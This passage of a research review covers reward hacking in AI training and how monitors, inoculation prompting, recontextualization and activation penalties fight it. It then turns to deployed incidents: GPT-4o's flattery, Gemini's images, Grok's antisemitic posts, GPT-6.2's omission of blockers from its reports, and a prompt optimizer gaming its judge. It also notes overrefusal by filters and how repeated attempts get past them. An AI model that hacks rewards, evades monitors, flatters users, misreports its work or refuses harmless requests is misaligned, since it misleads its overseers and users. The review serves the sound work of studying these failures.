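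The probe failed in two stages. At first, the models produced hacks that the probe would have missed even before training. Their activations shifted only after hacking had become common, and this shift made the probe detect less of it. Screening prevented the shift completely, perhaps because it doesn't directly reward a lower probe score. But screening didn't prevent the first kind of failure, and it brought no benefit with judges.

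Better-designed monitors reduced hacking in two other environments. In one, the model gives medical advice and earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the other, it writes biographies and can earn more by inventing details. Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold for flagging and used easier problems. They also switched to a stronger judge or, when using probes, to screening. Compared with no monitor, hacking in the medical environment fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge. In the biography environment, it fell by 86 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe, which caught just 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. The work's conference abstract reports a fall from 70–100% to 0%, which fits only some of these results.

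### Why hard problems encourage hacking

Hacking also depends on how often honest solutions succeed. When Wong and colleagues used easier programming problems, the share of unmonitored runs in which the model learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied a similar loophole and limited how many correct solutions could count in each update. The models started hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

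*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contains a proof that helps to explain this. If hacks and correct answers get the same top reward, the ideal result of training with a KL penalty leaves their proportions unchanged on every prompt:

$$\frac{p^*(\text{hack})}{p^*(\text{accepted})} = \frac{p_0(\text{hack})}{p_0(\text{accepted})},$$

where accepted answers are all those that get the top reward. If the starting model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, hacks make up 0.5% of the accepted answers before and after training. But on a problem that it never solves, every accepted answer is a hack, and training makes those answers more common.

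The result describes the ideal solution for each prompt separately. In a real run, the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a hack it learns on hard problems can spread to problems it could have solved. That would explain how a run can end with almost nothing but hacks.

The formula also supports changing the context in which the model generates its training answers. A prompt that makes hacks rarer lowers their share among the accepted answers, even if the reward is no more accurate.

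### Permitting the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts requesting or permitting the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before the model goes into use. Wichers and colleagues, among others, proposed in 2025 that the model would then learn to misbehave when asked to, rather than in general. The method steers the model through its inputs only during training and leaves the wrong reward in place.

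Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested how well inoculation limits the harm from training. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the format of those examples. When they added an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, nine of the ten trained models almost never did this when tested without a system prompt. When they put the training instruction back during testing, the rate was close to 100%. Some prompts that resembled the instruction also brought the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

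Another wording of the inoculation prompt worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to the original restored it. So the protection depends heavily on the wording, and a developer can't tell how strong the protection is by testing with ordinary prompts.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts restore more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce activations closer to those of the training context. Activation similarity predicts this effect better than text similarity does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a newly learned token to make the training context more distinctive, but every related cue tested still increases bad behaviour.

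On-policy training made evasion worse in the lie-detector experiments, but it reduced a side effect of inoculation in some models. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the training answers, using the same prompt after training led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects about 22% of the time. The rate was about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and similar but harmless prompts no longer had any effect. The improvement also appeared with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

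Mixing harmless data into the training set has the same weakness as inoculation. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, it seemed well behaved, giving harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. A system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string raised the rate to 25%.

One objection to inoculation is that it keeps bad habits from spreading to other situations but doesn't stop the hacking itself. A coding assistant works almost entirely on tasks that resemble its training, so a habit limited to such tasks still appears nearly all the time. The modest results for Qwen3-4B support the objection. So do experiments at Anthropic in 2025, where an inoculated model still hacked almost half the time when its prompt told it not to. An instruction that permits hacking also leads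 the model to discover hacks sooner. But inoculation often works for people whose true objective is to prevent broader misbehaviour.

In recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model first generates answers to a prompt that discourages the unwanted behaviour. The developer then trains it on those answers as if the prompt had permitted the behaviour. The training data then contains fewer hacks, and the model learns to behave well even when its instructions would let it cheat.

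Recontextualization makes hacks rarer, which lowers what Lyu and colleagues call exposure without improving the judge, whereas inoculation raises exposure during training. The best results in the recontextualization experiments came from steering the model away from hacks while it generated answers. This often prevented hacking altogether, though the samples were small. The method depends on the model following the discouraging prompt and on the developer knowing roughly what to discourage.

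### Keeping the model's reading of the prompt fixed

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes prompt KL regularization, a constraint that requires neither a detector nor a special instruction. A language model predicts each next token in the prompt as well as in its response, but the prompt predictions normally go unused because the text is already there. Prompt KL regularization penalizes differences between these predictions and those of the reference model. It applies this penalty only to the prompt, whereas the usual KL penalty applies to the response.

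On three reward-hacking tasks, this kept the hacking rate under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy on the real tasks was the same or better, and the reward was unchanged. The proposed explanation is that learning to hack involves changing how the model represents the task. The response draws on the prompt's activations, so a model that represents a problem as a test to get around will write a different answer from one that represents it as a problem to solve.

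Two further experiments support this explanation. Steering activations on prompt tokens gave better combinations of hacking rate and accuracy than steering them on response tokens. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking to a model or reduce it. The first result is relevant to common practice because contrastive activation addition, a widely used steering method, adds its vector at every token after the prompt, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) notes.

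Prompt KL regularization falls between input steering and output correction. It trains the weights on scored outputs, but limits how far training can change the model's processing of its input. It doesn't use a detector, so detector errors can't affect it, but it also can't distinguish a hack from a useful new skill. It could fail if a model can learn to hack without processing the prompt differently, or if its activations change in ways that barely affect its predictions of the prompt's text. Three tasks are too few to show how common such cases are.

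### One signal in the activations and in the reward

Wu and Tang used the same safety signal for steering and for a training penalty. They computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences, none about programming. Each pair contrasted an illegitimate way to score well with an honest one. In one method, they removed the shortcut component from the activations while the model generated its training answers. In the other, called advantage modification, they instead lowered the reward of answers that scored high on this direction.

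The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained models hacked when they could, and the percentage they solved when they couldn't.

| Method | Phi-4-mini, hacked | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama 3.2 3B, hacked | Llama 3.2 3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Steering during training | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
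| Advantage modification, additive | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Advantage modification, multiplicative | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

Wu and Tang conclude that a signal in the training objective suppresses hacking more robustly than steering. Their results with the multiplicative penalty support this, but the additive penalty did only slightly better than steering on hacking, and Phi-4-mini solved fewer problems with it. The form of the penalty seems to matter at least as much as where the signal is applied.

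The formulas show why. Let $z$ be an answer's shortcut score, measured in standard deviations above the group's average. For answers above the average, the two versions replace the reward $r$ with

$$r - \alpha z \qquad \text{and} \qquad r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-z}}\right).$$

Wu and Tang set $\alpha = 2$. A successful hack earns 3.5 before the adjustment. At $z = 1$, the additive version reduces this to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles. The multiplicative version reduces it to −1.6. With $\alpha = 1$, the multiplicative version would reduce it only to 0.9, so a hack would still earn more than an honest failure. In their experiments, the hacking rate on Phi-4-mini was 84.0% with $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9% with $\alpha = 2$.

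The stronger version also penalizes false alarms heavily. With $\alpha = 2$, any correct solution with an above-average score loses at least its whole reward. This did little harm when Wu and Tang trained models without the loophole. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

As described, the method takes the shortcut score from the activations at the last token of the prompt. In an ordinary language model, these are identical for all answers to the same prompt, so there would be no differences within a group to penalize. The experiments presumably used activations from the answers instead.

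Wu and Tang steered during training, so their comparison also doesn't show how steering would perform on a finished model. They suggest that the weights can adapt around the blocked direction, which wouldn't happen when the weights are fixed. They didn't compare steering on prompt tokens with steering elsewhere, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that prompt tokens are the better place to steer. Højmark and colleagues cite another case, from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which steering against the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

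Wu and Tang didn't vary the quality of the shortcut signal, which separated hacks from other answers very well in their tests. They found that the direction stayed almost the same during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, but they only checked this in models trained without the penalty. Wong and colleagues' probes lost accuracy when the reward depended on them, so the signal is most likely to fail in models trained with the penalty, which Wu and Tang didn't check.

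## What happened in deployed systems

Companies don't publish strength curves for their products. Outsiders mostly learn about a wrong safety signal when a product fails in public and the company explains what happened. From these explanations, they can learn how quickly people noticed the error, how many users it could reach and how the company undid it. They can't tell how common such errors are, because nobody counts the updates that went well. They can also rarely determine the cause, because companies tend to change several things at once.

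### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was far too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

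Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how that can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user ratings add 1.5. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the answer loses 0.5 points overall. Raising their weight to 30% still leaves a loss of 0.25. Three increases of that size bring the weight to 50%, and the answer then gains 0.25 points, so training starts to favour flattery.

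OpenAI's tests before launch didn't measure sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It was therefore evaluating the model partly with the kind of signal it had just trained the model to increase, much as NudeNet was used both to guide pictures and to grade them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

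The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. OpenAI says this quickly mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Changing the input was faster but only partly fixed the problem. Restoring the old weights was also quick, because OpenAI still had them. This qualifies Ostermann and colleagues' view that fine-tuning is hard to reverse. A company can't easily remove one bad behavior from an update and keep the rest, but it can return to a saved model within a day. Doing so discards the update's other changes, which in this case included work on memory and fresher data.

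The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had launched the update with a system prompt that had unintended effects. A leaked copy of that prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. In its longer account, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as a remedy. Outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the weights and how much from the prompt, though people often cite this case as an example of a bad reward.

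ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, a harm that affected one in 100,000 each week would affect 5,000 people a week, but a trial with 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of containing no cases. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate of harm.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that about three weeks later, pictures that inaccurately showed people of various ethnicities in historical settings went viral, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people that Thursday while it worked on the problem. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave the official explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

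Google reasonably wanted its model to show a variety of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want every player to have the same ethnicity. But the measures it used also applied to requests where variety made no sense, such as those for people in a particular historical context. Raghavan says the model also became much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

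Google wanted variety for requests that leave ethnicity open, like the one for football players, so those requests can't reveal the first error. A developer who tested mainly on them would see only success. The signal was roughly right for this common kind of request and wrong for a less common kind, and nothing limited it to the common kind.

It isn't clear whether Google changed a model's weights, users' prompts, or both. Raghavan writes only of "tuning" and doesn't mention prompts. Michigan Public (2024) took this to mean fine-tuning, which would put the error in the weights. Some observers suspected at the time that Gemini was adding words about ethnicity to users' prompts before the image model, Imagen 2, received them. Both could be true, because fine-tuning a model that writes prompts for another changes the second model's input. Since Google's account doesn't settle whether prompts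 were rewritten, the case is weak evidence about either method.

OpenAI returned to an earlier version, but Google turned off its model's ability to generate pictures of people and promised extensive testing before turning it back on. Google began restoring the feature in late August, about six months later. The shutdown stopped the bad pictures at once, but users also lost the good ones. An intervention that is easy to stop can still take a long time to repair, particularly if the developer wants to keep its intended benefit.

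### Three lines in Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the Grok team, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. The team then paused Grok's replies, removed the old code and began publishing the new system prompt.

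In this case, the instructions themselves stood in for what xAI wanted, presumably a lively and candid chatbot. No classifier or reward model was involved. According to a statement from Grok's account, reproduced by Willison (2025), the team ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and traced the behaviour to three instructions: to be blunt and not worry about offending people who are politically correct; to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the response; and to reply like a human, keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

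According to the statement, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies above its core values in some circumstances, and to reinforce hateful views that users had already expressed in a thread. Only the first line looks risky. The other two could appear in the instructions of almost any social media assistant. They probably do little harm in a friendly thread but a lot in a hateful one, so a reviewer would have to consider different kinds of threads to see the risk.

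A review of the official prompt might not have caught them anyway, because they came back through a code change. Publishing a system prompt opens it to inspection only if the published text is everything the model reads.

Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role too. The team's ablations are better evidence than most companies offer, but the statement gives no figures for them. The ablations can show that the behaviour depended on the three lines when everything else was in place, but not that the same lines would cause it in a differently trained model or without the earlier change.

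Grok's failure lasted 16 hours, while OpenAI acted about three days after its rollout began. The kind of failure probably affected the speed of detection more than whether the error was in the prompt or the weights. Grok's posts were public and shocking, while GPT-4o's flattery took place in private conversations with people who often liked it. These cases therefore don't show that errors in prompts come to light faster than errors in weights.

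### An optimized prompt in contract review

Flattery annoyed some users, which served as a warning. There was no such warning in Wahi's contract-review system, where the prompt had gained only vocabulary that the judge favoured. The judge's pass rate jumped, which looked like a real improvement, and only the separate measure of precision showed that it wasn't.

The system that Wahi now uses, called PROCTOR, divides the work so that no component can both propose a change to a prompt and apply it. One language model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit and a third reviews the draft. Fixed mechanical checks can reject an edit that the reviewer would approve. If an edit passes, the system runs the tests again and keeps the new prompt only if

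$$R(\text{new prompt}) \ge R(\text{old prompt}),$$

where $R$ is the measured pass rate on the training cases. In about 50 rounds of optimization, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Count | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell | 6 | One suite dropped from 88.9% to 33.3% |
| Edit told the model to read files or run commands | 3 | The system forbids such instructions |
| Too many examples added | 2 | The drafting model's own rules allowed up to three; the check allowed one |
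| Scoring rubric replaced by a placeholder | 1 | Wahi elsewhere says that only a human audit caught this |
| Model passed an impossible test case | 1 | It had found stored answers |

The six drops are the best evidence here that prompts are easy to reverse. The reviewing model had approved all six edits, at least one did severe damage, and the system restored the old prompt automatically. But this safeguard uses the same score as the optimizer, so it would have kept the vocabulary trick, which raised the pass rate. The reviewing model might reject the wording, but it is also a language-model judge, and the text it reads is written to pass its review.

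A misleading score can cause a system to adopt a broken prompt. In an early prototype, an optimizer was rewriting the instructions for a judge that rates code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the software couldn't read, so the software silently recorded every rating as a 3. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's answers were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the placeholder prompt. Anyone who opened the file would have seen the problem immediately. Prompts have the advantage that people can inspect them, but a better score gives people little reason to do so.

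Testing also uses the most compute. In one run with 100 cases, the three language models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose, draft and review an edit, and the tests used about 45 million, roughly 3,000 times as many. Restoring an old prompt takes almost no compute, but finding out that it needs restoring can take that much testing.

In the companion paper on prompts, selection and weights, Wahi points out that if a developer trains a model on answers written under a faulty prompt, the fault passes into the weights, and deleting the prompt no longer removes it. To undo such an error, the developer needs records of which prompt produced which training examples.

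### Instructions that patch a trained fault

OpenAI used a prompt to limit the damage from GPT-4o for about a day, but it relies on instructions as a longer-term patch for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came out in November 2026. They performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but they more often left out known obstacles, such as a missing file, when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section on "blocker deception".

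OpenAI found this fault in its own tests and disclosed it at release, so there was no public incident. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A reward that favours reports of success could have caused them, but this is only a guess.

The patch is easy to change or remove, and OpenAI didn't have to retrain the model or give up its other improvements. But it works only where the instructions appear. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same weights but has to write its own instructions. If retraining had worked, it would have fixed the fault everywhere the model is used, but it could also have introduced a new fault that was just as widespread.

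The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use than in tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new Astra shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and expects evaluations to become more misleading as this continues. A model that recognizes a test might more faithfully follow an instruction to report obstacles than it would in ordinary use. The same doubt would apply to a fix made by retraining.

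### A filter that only blocks

All the interventions so far changed what the model wrote or drew. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers leave the model unchanged and control whether its answer reaches the user. Anthropic trains them on machine-written examples based on a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. They monitor conversations with its Claude models for help with dangerous weapons and similar harms, and stop the response when they detect it.

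In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested the first public version of its classifiers on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past Claude's safety training. Claude blocked 14% of them alone and over 95% with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic reports that a later version refused 0.05% of production traffic.

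For any single request, such a filter can only move probability from answers to refusals, so its mistakes have a limited effect. If the classifier misses a harmful answer, the user gets what the model would have written without the filter. If it raises a false alarm, the user loses a harmless answer. Neither mistake can make the model write something worse than before, whereas Grok's instructions did.

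A filter gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose it has a 95% chance of catching each harmful answer, independently of the others. A person who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real errors aren't independent, and an attacker who finds wording that the filter consistently misses doesn't need 20 attempts. A provider can respond by limiting repeated requests or suspending accounts, without changing the model or the filter.

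False alarms can also fall mostly on a few people. If virology questions made up 0.5% of traffic and all the refusals in the 0.05% were false alarms on those questions, the filter would refuse one virology question in ten. The average refusal rate would look excellent, but a virologist would find the product close to useless for some kinds of work. Anthropic could correct this quickly by changing the threshold or replacing the classifier, but only if it measured refusals separately for the people most likely to get them.
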